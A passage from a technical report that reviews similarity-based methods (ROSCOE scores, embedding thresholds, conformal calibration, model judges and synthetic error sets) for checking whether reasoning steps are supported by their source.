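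Golovneva and colleagues include the question in the source, so a step that repeats a user's false premise can score as supported. They exclude earlier steps from the source. ROSCOE does compare steps with earlier ones, but it counts high similarity as repetition and lowers the score. A check that accepts verified steps as premises would count the same similarity as support.

The score closest to this report's subject is Faithfulness-Step, the mean of the alignment values:

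$$\text{Faithfulness-Step} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i$$

It is still in use. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes it among the automatic scores it applies to models' explanations.

Faithfulness-Token adds a comparison at the level of tokens. For each token in a step, the program finds the most similar token in the source and computes an alignment value in the same way. It then averages the step values and token values together:

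$$\text{Faithfulness-Token} = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\alpha_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M_i}\alpha^{\text{token}}_{i,j}\right)$$

*Mᵢ* is the number of tokens in step *i*, and *M* is the number in the whole chain. Each token counts as much as a whole step, so the score depends mostly on the token values. In a chain of five steps with eight tokens each, 40 of the 45 values come from tokens.

This variant detects invented subjects better than false combinations of real ones. In step (d), "operator" and "leak" have no close counterpart in the source. In contrast, every word of "Pump B failed inspection" appears somewhere in P1 to P3. The matches won't be perfect because token vectors depend on context, but no word in the step lacks a close counterpart.

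### The Hallucination score

Golovneva and colleagues define a hallucination as information that is missing from the problem statement and is also irrelevant or wrong. Relevant, correct background knowledge is therefore allowed. To recognise it, their Hallucination score uses a reference solution, which is a correct chain of steps supplied with the problem. If *αᵢ* is a step's alignment with the source and *βᵢ* is its alignment with the reference, the score is

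$$\text{Hallucination} = 1 - \max_{i}\,(1-\alpha_i)(1-\beta_i)$$

As with the other scores, higher is better, despite the name. Suppose that the step "a pump that is shut down moves no water" has an alignment of 0.60 with the source, but an alignment of 0.98 with the reference solution, which contains nearly the same sentence. Subtracting each alignment from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008. If no other step has a larger product, the chain scores 1 − 0.008 = 0.992, so the background fact barely lowers the score.

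A step orthogonal to every sentence in both texts has an alignment of 0.5 with each, so the product is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. The score would reach 0 only if the step's vector pointed in exactly the opposite direction to every sentence in both texts. If unrelated sentences have cosines of about 0.35, as in the drug study, an irrelevant step would score about 0.89. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrow and close to the top.

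A step scores high if it is similar to either the source or the reference solution. Step (c), with its illustrative cosine of 0.88 to P2, has an alignment of 0.94 with the source. Even if the step were orthogonal to the reference solution, the product would be only 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the score would be 0.97. Including the reference solution helps avoid flagging sound background knowledge, but it does little to detect a false step that resembles the source.

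Needing a correct solution also limits where people can use the score. Benchmarks include correct solutions, but a user checking a model's answer about a contract doesn't have one.

### Training an encoder on damaged solutions

Golovneva and colleagues took SimCSE, a sentence encoder trained with contrastive learning, and trained it further on seven datasets of mathematics, logic and common-sense problems with written solutions. Each training example contained a problem's context, its correct solution and a damaged copy of that solution.

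Twelve rules produced the damage. Some repeat, remove, swap or shuffle steps, while others negate a step, insert one from another problem, replace a named entity or add a grammar mistake. Four more rules, used for mathematics, change numbers or operations.

Golovneva and colleagues trained the encoder with the type of contrastive loss described earlier, using a temperature of 0.05. The loss pulled the correct solution's vector towards the context's vector and pushed the damaged copy's vector away. They drew 500,000 examples from each dataset, with repetition, and ran five epochs. Every 100 training steps, they tested the encoder on separate problems. They kept the version with the largest average difference between cos(context, correct solution) and cos(context, damaged solution).

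A premise check needs to detect some of this damage. Ordinary contrastive training often lacks near misses such as a solution with one negated step. However, the encoder was trained on whole contexts and whole solutions, while ROSCOE applies it to single steps and single source sentences to compute Faithfulness-Step.

If one of five steps contains a negation, the training example labels the whole solution as worse without identifying the step responsible. A shuffled solution contains only sound steps, so learning to recognise shuffled solutions doesn't help a check that examines steps individually.

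Golovneva and colleagues saw signs of this drawback. The extra training improved most of their scores but not those for repetition, and they suspect it made the encoder somewhat worse with words and single sentences. The largest improvement was on ASDIV, a set of arithmetic problems. They attribute this to the equations in the training data, but ASDIV solutions also have only one step, so each whole solution is a single step.

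### Mean or minimum

Suppose nine steps in a chain have alignment values of 0.95 and one has a value of 0.60, corresponding to cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.20. The chain's Faithfulness-Step score is (9 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.915, the same as for a chain of ten steps that all paraphrase the source a little loosely. The minimum alignment value is 0.60, which makes the bad step obvious.

A single bad step changes the mean less in a longer chain. In a chain of *N* steps, one step at 0.60 lowers the mean by 0.35/*N*, which is 0.035 for 10 steps and 0.0035 for 100. Golovneva and colleagues found that their embedding-based scores varied by about 0.01 unless they fixed the random seed. In any chain of more than 35 steps, a single bad step would change the mean by less than that.

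ROSCOE's contradiction score takes the highest probability of contradiction between any step and any source sentence, because a contradiction anywhere in the chain signals that the overall argument has failed. The same reasoning applies to an unsupported step if the answer depends on it, which is a good reason not to use the mean to detect unsupported steps.

But the minimum can give a fully supported chain a low score because of one oddly worded step, and the risk grows with the chain's length. Suppose each supported step independently has a 2% chance of scoring below 0.70 because of unusual wording. Then 18% of fully supported 10-step chains will have a minimum below 0.70, as will 55% of 40-step chains. A remark such as "Let me check each pump" has the same effect if the extraction stage leaves it in. To find bad steps, it is better to use each step's score separately. Combining the scores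 makes sense only when someone needs a single number for a chain, for example to compare two models.

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, keep both kinds of information. They designed their tests for systems, such as those in banks, that answer questions from retrieved documents. For each answer sentence *aᵢ*, they take its highest cosine with any sentence *cⱼ* in the documents and average the results over the *k* sentences of the answer:

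$$S_{\text{groundedness}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\cos(a_i, c_j)$$

Sudjianto and colleagues then report the answer sentence with the lowest maximum similarity as a possible hallucination. In the ten-step example, the groundedness score would be (9 × 0.90 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.83. Rescaling it as ROSCOE does gives (1 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.915, so the two averages are the same measure on different scales. They also propose a minimum and a weighted mean for judging whether documents and answers are relevant to a question, but for groundedness they give only the plain mean.

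They prefer these scores to a language model's verdict because bank validators have to explain their methods, and a model acting as judge may make the same errors as the model it is judging. The scores are easy to calculate by hand from the vectors, but the vectors come from a neural network, and nobody can tell from them why two sentences have a cosine of 0.83. A validator could therefore defend the matched pair of sentences more easily than the score.

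Replacing the maximum with another way of combining the similarities doesn't necessarily help. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested the maximum, the mean and a softmax weighting, which favours higher values, on 5,000 examples, checking answers rather than reasoning steps. All three had an AUROC of about 0.41, which is worse than chance.

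*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), which studies medical and mathematical problems, objects to the approach more generally. It reports that existing reasoning metrics gave similar scores to models of differing ability, and argues that a step can resemble the question without being correct or useful, since models often reason from their own knowledge or from earlier steps. A medical exam question describes a patient but doesn't list the facts needed for a diagnosis, so a good step often has to go beyond the text. This matters less when the task tells the model to use only the source, although steps deduced from earlier ones can still have low similarity to it.

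### Tokens, sentences and passages

ROSCOE and the groundedness score mainly compare sentences. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, shows two alternatives. One score treats the whole response *r* and each document *d* as single units:

$$S = 1 - \max_{d}\cos(r, d)$$

The other score is the share of content tokens in the response whose best match in the documents has a similarity below 0.3. For both scores, a higher value is more suspicious.

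Scoring a whole response at once can miss an invented claim, just as scoring an unsplit sentence can, and the score doesn't show which sentence is responsible. The token score is more specific. In a response with 20 content tokens, an invented drug name that counts as one token would add 0.05 to the score. But it would add nothing if the name appeared anywhere in the documents, even in connection with a different patient.

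Sentences are a reasonable compromise for checking steps, as long as the extraction stage has separated compound claims, but a single source sentence can be too short. If a report says, "Pump B was inspected on 3 March. The result was a failure," neither sentence fully matches "Pump B failed inspection", but the pair does. The program can add each pair of neighbouring source sentences to the list of candidates, though this roughly doubles the list and makes unsupported steps more likely to match something by chance.

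Encoders also have length limits. Golovneva and colleagues trained theirs on texts of up to 512 tokens, while current reasoning traces can run to thousands. Some of ROSCOE's scores compare the whole chain with the whole source. If the encoder truncates long inputs, those scores would cover only the beginning of a long trace.

Removing the limit on input length may not be enough. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested a check that classifies a text by comparing its vector with those of labelled examples, rather than by finding the nearest premise. Its AUROC was about 0.47–0.55 on HaluBench, a set of passages with questions and answers. The AUROC stayed in that range with a newer encoder that could process the full text, and even on texts short enough to fit within the old limit. The paper attributes this to the comparison being too coarse to detect whether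 an answer is consistent with a passage.

### The same idea in machine translation

All these scores assume that faithful output lies close to its source in a shared embedding space. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey, describes this general assumption and begins its account of similarity-based detection with translation. The assumption is easiest to justify there because a translation has one source sentence and should have the same meaning, so there is no need to search for a premise, and the symmetry of the cosine is appropriate.

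Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations that earlier researchers had selected as suspicious and annotated by hand. Of these, 323 were hallucinations, meaning that much or all of the translation was unrelated to the original. In an extreme case, a sentence about the view from a window might be translated as praise for the hotel staff.

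The method took the cosine between the original and its translation, using encoders trained to place sentences from different languages in the same space:

| Encoder | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached translations |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| LASER | 0.794 | 0.912 |

Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to training. LaBSE learned to rank translations, which encourages it to place bad ones further from the original than good ones. LASER's training relied on the similarity of matching sentences, without a ranking task. Both encoders missed most of the translation errors that were not hallucinations.

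Those smaller errors are the closest counterpart to step (c), which stays on the subject but gets a fact wrong. Step (d) is more like a detached translation. Reasoning is also harder to score than translation because a good deduction may combine two premises into a statement that resembles neither, rather than repeating its source as a good translation does.

### Encoders in current use

Many recent studies still use encoders from around 2019 to 2021. The two search-engine studies use Sentence-BERT, and *ReGround* uses all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the three encoders that Golovneva and colleagues compared. Newer families such as BGE, GTE and Qwen3-Embedding are now used alongside these older encoders. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses both old and new ones. On HaluEval QA, a set of real and hallucinated answers, plain cosine similarity scored 0.941, compared with 0.748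 for a small entailment model and about 0.78–0.82 for the paper's own angle-based score. The paper notes that the hallucinated answers in this set lie unusually far from the correct ones.

*SEFORA* (2026), which compares pieces of feedback on student essays, provides some evidence that a newer encoder can help. Similarity scores from two older encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, had correlations below 0.3 with human ratings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only when a short description of the text came before each piece of feedback. The result depended heavily on that description, and according to the paper, the agreement is still too low for reliable evaluation.

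| Work | What it compares | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* | Answers and cited pages | Sentence-BERT |
| *The Semantic Illusion* | Responses and retrieved documents | BGE-base-en-v1.5 |
| *ReGround* | Review comments and evidence in papers | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| *SEFORA* | Pieces of feedback | text-embedding-3-large |
| *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* | Texts and labelled examples | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |

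*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses step vectors to find repetition within a trace rather than to compare steps with a source. It represents each reasoning step by an average of its token vectors, weighted by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. It then groups steps whose cosine similarity to a group's centre exceeds 0.7 and keeps one step from each group.

Other systems no longer use cosine similarity to decide whether a source supports a claim. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, found that ROSCOE's scores only weakly tracked deliberate damage to traces from recent reasoning models. The evidence part of their own score uses the estimated probabilities that the evidence entails or contradicts each step. A step's score starts at 0.5, rises with the probability of entailment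 and falls with the probability of contradiction. They still average these scores over the chain, so one contradicted step in a long trace can be hard to detect.

*SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting answers unsupported by their context, tests both small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations and models trained to judge the text directly. Unlike a nearest-premise score, the judge that Nie and colleagues used on news questions has a separate "neutral" label for transitions and other remarks that add no facts.

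## Turning a similarity score into a flag

A nearest-premise score ranks steps from most to least suspicious. Turning the ranking into flags requires a threshold. The probability that a step is supported depends on its score but also on how common unsupported steps are, so a cosine threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean "80% likely to be supported".

Suppose that 10% of supported steps and 20% of unsupported steps have a cosine close to 0.8. If 5% of all steps are unsupported, a step with that cosine has a 90% chance of being supported. If 35% are unsupported, roughly the share of claims that the untrained chemistry model fabricated, the chance falls to 48%.

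### The same cosine from different encoders

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 from one encoder had an average human rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs with a cosine near 0.8 from another averaged only 0.189. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well but placed their scores in different ranges.

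The table gives the results for a program that accepts every pair with a score of at least 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
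| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

A check that flags everything below 0.8 would therefore be strict with the first encoder and lax with the last. Part of the reason is the temperature of the contrastive loss. E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a correct match whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than an incorrect one's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight, so training does little to push the two further apart. At a temperature of 0.05, the same gap gives a ratio of only 2.7.

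The last column shows the effect of a correction that Tacheny fitted to each encoder separately, using other pairs from the same benchmark. It passes the cosine *s* through an S-shaped curve:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

With *a* = 20 and *b* = −17, for example, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.27 and a cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.73. This stretches a narrow band of high cosines over most of the scale.

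The correction makes it easier to change encoders, but it can't help a premise check tell supported steps from unsupported ones. The correction curve always rises, so it keeps the steps in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the unsupported step "Pump B failed inspection" scored higher than a sound deduction before the correction, it will still score higher afterward.

The corrected value estimates how similar people would find two sentences, not the probability that one supports the other. The estimate also depends on the ratings used to fit the correction curves. When Tacheny applied the same curves to two other rated datasets, the corrected scores were too low on both, and for three of the six encoders they matched people's ratings less well than the raw cosines did.

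### The same threshold on different datasets

A threshold can also fail when the encoder stays the same but the texts change. Golovneva and colleagues looked for a fixed threshold that would separate damaged reasoning chains from clean ones across several datasets. Within each dataset, the scores of damaged and clean chains overlapped little. But a threshold of about 0.95, chosen on the deductive problems of EntailmentBank, would flag almost every chain, including the clean ones, in EQASC, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions.

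This example uses ROSCOE's Info-Chain score, which compares the whole chain with the whole source. The damaged chains contained repeated steps. A score of 0.95 on ROSCOE's scale corresponds to a cosine of 0.90. The nearest-premise score is computed for each step separately, so its threshold might shift by a different amount.

It probably shifts for a similar reason, though. EntailmentBank's chains combine facts that the source provides, while a good common-sense explanation often brings in a fact that the question leaves out. That would lower the similarity scores of good chains. Golovneva and colleagues found the same kind of drift in the older metrics they used for comparison, and concluded that a classifier needs calibration for changes in both the mean and the spread of scores.

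### Setting a threshold with labelled errors

Split conformal prediction avoids choosing a number in advance. Someone labels a sample of errors, and the program sets the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of them. *The Semantic Illusion*, a preprint by the independent researcher Debu Sinha, applies this to answers based on retrieved documents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled hallucinations of the kind the check will face.
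2. Give each one a suspicion score, with higher values for more suspicious answers. For a nearest-premise check, this could be 1 minus the highest cosine.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th lowest as the threshold, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down and α is the share of hallucinations the user is willing to miss.
4. Flag every new answer whose score is at or above the threshold.

With 99 labelled hallucinations and α = 0.05, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The 99 scores leave 100 places in the ranking where a new hallucination could land, and it is equally likely to land in any of them. Only five of these places are below the threshold, so the check misses at most 5% of new hallucinations:

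$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hallucination}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The result holds for any encoder and any distribution of scores. With fewer than 19 examples, *k* would be 0, and the program could promise 95% recall only by flagging everything. (Anyone implementing this should note that the revised version of Sinha's preprint defines high scores as suspicious but then prints a rule that flags low ones.)

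The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the rate for any one threshold may be slightly higher or lower. On one dataset, Sinha measured recall of 96.2% ± 1.8% with 300 calibration examples and 95.4% ± 0.7% with 1,000.

The argument assumes that new hallucinations are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order in which they were drawn carries no information. Calibrating on one model and then checking another can break this assumption, as can moving from contracts to patient records. Steps from the same reasoning trace also share a source and often repeat an error, so we learn less about a new trace from 600 unsupported steps in 30 traces than from 600 that each come from a different trace.

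Recall can also be high on average but lower for some kinds of unsupported step. If 80% of unsupported steps introduce an invented subject and the check catches them all, it can miss a quarter of the remaining 20% and still reach 95% recall. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025) describes a variant of conformal filtering whose guarantee applies within each subject area, though someone still has to decide which groups matter.

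The biggest gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't limit false positives, because the calculation uses no supported examples. A useless score that gave every answer the same value would still meet the guarantee. Its threshold would equal that value, so the check would catch every hallucination by flagging every answer.

A better score can still have the same problem, as the pump example shows. Step (c), the false claim about pump B, has a cosine of 0.88 with P2, which gives it a suspicion score of 0.12. Step (d), the invented leak, scores 0.74. If more than 5% of the labelled errors score no higher than (c), a 95% recall target requires a threshold of 0.12 or lower. The check then flags every sound paraphrase and deduction whose closest source sentence has a cosine under 0.88.

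### False positive rates on four datasets

Sinha averaged three scores, so the test is not purely one of embeddings. Two are the whole-response distance and the token score described earlier. The third comes from an entailment model, DeBERTa. After calibrating on labelled hallucinations, Sinha measured how many faithful answers the check flagged at a 95% recall target:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | False positive rate |
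|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers swapped for answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-4 | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

Conformal prediction brought the check close to its recall target on the first two datasets, with 95.8% on Natural Questions and 94.5% on HaluEval. But the check was useless on HaluEval because it also flagged every faithful answer. Replacing the encoder with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did not solve the problem, and neither did using models that read the answer and document together.

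Sinha's Natural Questions examples use answers taken from other documents. These answers usually concern a different subject, like the invented leak in step (d), so they are almost certain to be far from the source. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about errors that stay on the subject.

The 88% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 65 faithful RAGTruth answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 95%. On WikiBio, about 92% of the examples are hallucinations, so 92% of flags would be correct if every example were flagged. With 95% recall and a 50% false positive rate, the check would improve on this slightly, with about 96% of its flags correct. But it would classify only about 91% of all examples correctly, slightly fewer than flagging everything would.

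The WikiBio analysis is also inconsistent. Sinha says the score's direction is reversed on this dataset, but the printed means differ in the same direction as those for HaluEval. I would put little weight on the 50% figure until someone reruns that analysis.

### Overlap and the low tail

Sinha attributes the HaluEval result to a tail of hallucinations that look almost exactly like faithful answers. Such a tail can produce that result. Suppose a score places 90% of hallucinations above every faithful answer and the other 10% below every faithful answer. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold low enough to catch 95% of hallucinations also flags every faithful answer.

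But the means in the first version of the preprint suggest a simpler problem. Hallucinated answers had an average suspicion score of 0.332 and faithful ones 0.302, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, the AUROC would be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.332 - 0.302}{\sqrt{0.14^2 + 0.12^2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than chance. The normal approximation also puts the threshold for 95% recall at about 0.10, where the check would already flag 95% of faithful answers. The real threshold fell to 0.060 because more hallucinations had very low scores than the approximation predicts. So the tail accounts for the last few percentage points, and the overlap of the two groups accounts for the rest.

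Lowering the recall target didn't make the check useful. Its false positive rate was 90% at 81% recall and about 78% at 67% recall. Flagging answers at random would have been better, since the false positive rate would then equal the recall on average.

*The Semantic Illusion* first appeared on 17 December 2025, and a revised version followed a day later. The revised version gives an AUROC of 0.81 for the average of the three scores on the same dataset, but a score with the two operating points above can't have an AUROC higher than about 0.72. Either the score or the data changed between versions, or some of the figures are wrong.

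In the revision, a tail of high-scoring hallucinations is a much better explanation for the 100% false positive rate. DeBERTa gave faithful answers an average entailment probability of 0.93, compared with 0.42 for hallucinated ones. Many hallucinations scored close to 0, but enough scored close to 1 that reaching 95% recall meant flagging everything below about 0.999, including nearly all faithful answers. Both versions report the same false positive rate, but they imply different remedies. A small group of well-disguised errors could be sent to a slower check, but that doesn't help much if the score barely separates faithful answers from hallucinated ones.

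### The comparison with a model judge

Sinha also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 HaluEval examples as "faithful" or "hallucination". It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%). The preprint's main comparison is between this 7% and the 100% from the calibrated scores.

That comparison favors the judge, which caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the similarity threshold was set to catch 95%. The judge is still far better when both catch 67%, wrongly flagging 7% of the non-hallucinated answers compared with about 78% for the similarity check. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, each check would catch about 33 of them, but the judge would raise about 67 false alarms and the similarity check about 740.

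A judge that misses one hallucination in three would not meet the 95% target either, and a one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini detects differences that the three scores miss, but not that a judge can achieve high recall with few false alarms.

The reported figures for the judge are also inconsistent. An appendix to the first version gives its false positive rate as 11%. The revision lists the 7% in a column for 95% recall and reports an AUROC of 0.94, but a yes-or-no judge with 67% recall and 7% false positives has an AUROC of (0.67 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.80. The cost estimates differ even more: about $0.10 per 1,000 queries in the first version and $15 in the revision. The revision's claim that reliable checking costs 30 times as much therefore depends on a very uncertain number.

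### How far the results apply

Sinha contrasts "synthetic" hallucinations in Natural Questions with "real" ones in HaluEval. However, *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT produced HaluEval's false answers in response to task-specific prompts. These deliberate, plausible errors may be harder to spot than the mistakes a model makes when asked for a correct answer. RAGTruth is better evidence about ordinary mistakes because its models were not prompted to make errors.

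The false answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer than the correct ones, according to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). This might help explain why the check did worse than random flagging. A two-word correct answer can have a fairly low cosine similarity to its source sentence, while a longer false answer may reuse most of that sentence. Comparing answers of equal length would test this explanation.

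It is hard to tell from HaluEval results how well embeddings work in general. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* found that plain cosine similarity did well on HaluEval's question-answering part. But in *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that word overlap between HaluEval's false answers and the reference answers was enough to give an AUROC of 0.98. Word overlap can't be used as a check in practice, because it requires the correct answer, but this result shows how strongly the wording differs. A detector can score well on such data by learning how the false answers are phrased.

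Embedding scores aren't the only ones that do poorly on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on it, and all had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. Most of these methods use a model's internal activations or compare several of its answers. Sinha's 88% may therefore be due as much to a hard dataset as to a weak score.

Sinha suggests that modern hallucinations are so hard to detect because models are trained on human preferences, and people reward answers that sound plausible. This can't be tested with the four datasets, because they differ in task, length and method of construction as well as in the model that wrote the answers, and in one of them the model was told to produce errors.

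These experiments score whole answers, which is their largest limitation for premise citations. A nearest-premise score might do better on errors like step (d), which are easier to spot in isolation, but it would have less of an advantage on errors like step (c). Sound deductions could also raise its false positive rate.

The preprint has one author, and there seems to be no published replication or reply. Its central warning doesn't depend on the disputed numbers, because the calibration guarantees recall without limiting the false positive rate. But the 0%, 100%, 88% and 50% describe one combination of scores on four sets of answers, so anyone who wants the rates for reasoning steps will have to measure them on labelled steps.

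### Calibrating for false alarms or for what remains

A user with little time for reviewing flags may prefer to limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this by calibrating on examples without hallucinations. The program counts how many of the *n* clean examples look at least as suspicious as the new one and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number at least as suspicious}}{n + 1}$$

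If three of 99 supported steps score at least as high as a new step, *p* is 4/100, or 0.04. Flagging only steps with *p* ≤ 0.05 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, on average over calibration samples. This threshold does not guarantee any level of recall. With a score as weak as Sinha's on HaluEval, the check would presumably miss most errors.

*CiteGuard* selects which claims are safe to keep instead of which to flag. It assumes that each claim is unsupported and converts the claim's match with the evidence into a *p*-value against that assumption. It then keeps claims using procedures that control the false discovery rate, here the expected share of kept claims that are unsupported. This rate is closer than recall to what a reader wants to know. Other systems calibrate against decoy values.

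*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies a stricter guarantee, that every claim left in a response is factual. For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. If the false claims have support scores of 0.4 and 0.7, that threshold is 0.7. With 99 calibration responses and a 10% error allowance, the method takes the 90th-lowest of these thresholds and deletes every claim that doesn't score above it. Because the method calibrates on whole responses, the claims within a response can depend on each other, which would also suit reasoning traces.

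Chen and colleagues tested this filter on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. It often met strict targets by deleting so much that the response was empty or no longer useful. An empty response counts as a success under the usual measure because it contains no false claims, much as flagging everything gives perfect recall. The researchers therefore also report how often any claim survives and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. The guarantee failed when the calibration data no longer resembled the test data, or when the researchers added distracting material.

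## Testing a check against labelled reasoning

We need steps with known labels to measure how often a check misses unsupported steps and how often it flags supported ones. Researchers usually get them by corrupting correct reasoning, inserting a fabricated statement into a model's own reasoning, or having people annotate what a model wrote. The first two methods are quick, but they can leave clues that real errors would not. Annotation avoids this problem, but it is slow and may turn up very few relevant errors.

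### Damaging correct reasoning

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE on six datasets that come with written solutions: EntailmentBank, EQASC, ProofWriter (logic puzzles made of facts and rules) and three sets of maths problems (MATH, AQUA and ASDIV). They damaged half of the solutions using the rules described earlier, so a good score should be lower for that half. The table shows what each kind of damage would do to the short chain "Pump A failed inspection. So pump A is shut down."

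| Damage | Example | Unsupported step? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | "Pump A failed inspection" appears twice | No |
| Remove a step | "Pump A failed inspection" disappears | No |
| Shuffle all steps, or swap two | The conclusion comes before its reason | No |
| Add a grammar mistake | "Pump A inspection failed" | No |
| Negate a step | "Pump A did not fail inspection" | Yes, and the source contradicts it |
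| Replace a name | "Pump B failed inspection" | Yes |
| Insert a step from another problem | "The squirrel is round" | Yes |
| Change or shuffle numbers or operations (four kinds, for mathematics only) | "3 × 4" becomes "3 × 5" | Usually |

Only three of the eight general kinds create an unsupported step. A check could do very well on the other five even if it couldn't detect whether the source supports the step.

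The labels take almost no work to produce because the program records each change it makes. But the changes leave clues, since negation usually adds the word "not", and an inserted step is off topic and makes the chain longer.

ROSCOE's Perplexity-Step score measures how well a language model predicts each step, without using the source. On EQASC, it still separated chains with an inserted step from clean chains with an AUROC of about 0.98. It did nearly as well on repeated steps (0.97), but it almost always scored chains with a missing step as better than clean ones (0.02). This pattern suggests that the score mostly reflected the number of steps.

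### Inserting a fabricated statement

A test can also start from a model's own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata cut reasoning traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of their length. They changed the part before the cut, usually only its last step, and let the same model continue. One of the seven changes inserted a "hallucinated fact", which a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote to fit the reasoning so far.

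In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The inserted sentence was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. This is false for 20, for example, because 180 is not 10 less than 520. The inserted sentence is much closer to the problem's subject than a step from another problem would be, and its exact position is known.

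The study measured whether models recovered from a false statement, not whether a detector could find it. The nine models usually still reached the right answer, so a correct final answer is poor evidence that every step is sound. The undamaged traces could therefore still contain errors, even though Von Recum and colleagues chose problems that all the models answered correctly. A detector test built from these traces would need someone to check the undamaged steps too.

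Anyone who reuses this method for detection should also look out for two clues:

- **A change of author.** Qwen's sentence may differ in style from the surrounding text. The study already contains a good control for this, because in another of the seven changes Qwen adds a correct step. A detector that flags those as often as the false ones is probably responding to style.
- **The model's reaction.** After the false claim about multiplying by 9, the model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unaltered traces. The rate rose immediately after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. A detector that reads ahead could simply look for "Wait". The nearest-premise score can't do this because it reads only the step itself.

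The inserted sentence also began with "I know that", which presents the claim as general knowledge rather than as supported by the problem. A test of premise citations should use wording such as "The problem states that" or name a premise. Some of the inserted claims should be true but absent from the source. Otherwise, a detector could succeed by using background knowledge to identify false statements.

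In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) built an earlier synthetic set from correct solutions to maths problems. A language model first decided whether a step suited a particular type of error, and Llama-3-70B then wrote the faulty step. They did this for six types of error and trained a separate detector for each. Two types are especially relevant here. "Context inconsistency" includes saying that someone gave away three apples when the user said two. "Fabrication" is a claim that neither the context nor world knowledge can verify, such as a population figure for Atlantis.

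On the synthetic data, the trained detectors beat GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku at finding context inconsistencies but did worse at finding fabrications. Li, Luo and Du attribute the weaker fabrication results to the larger models' greater knowledge. That knowledge would help much less in a test that only checks whether the supplied source supports a claim.

Because Llama wrote both the training errors and the synthetic test errors, a detector could have learned patterns specific to Llama. The researchers therefore had five experts label solutions by ChatGPT, 50 for each type of error, and found similar trends. The experts agreed well (kappa = 0.79). However, every selected solution contained at least one error of the target type, so the set can't be used to estimate how common these errors are or how often a detector would flag error-free solutions.

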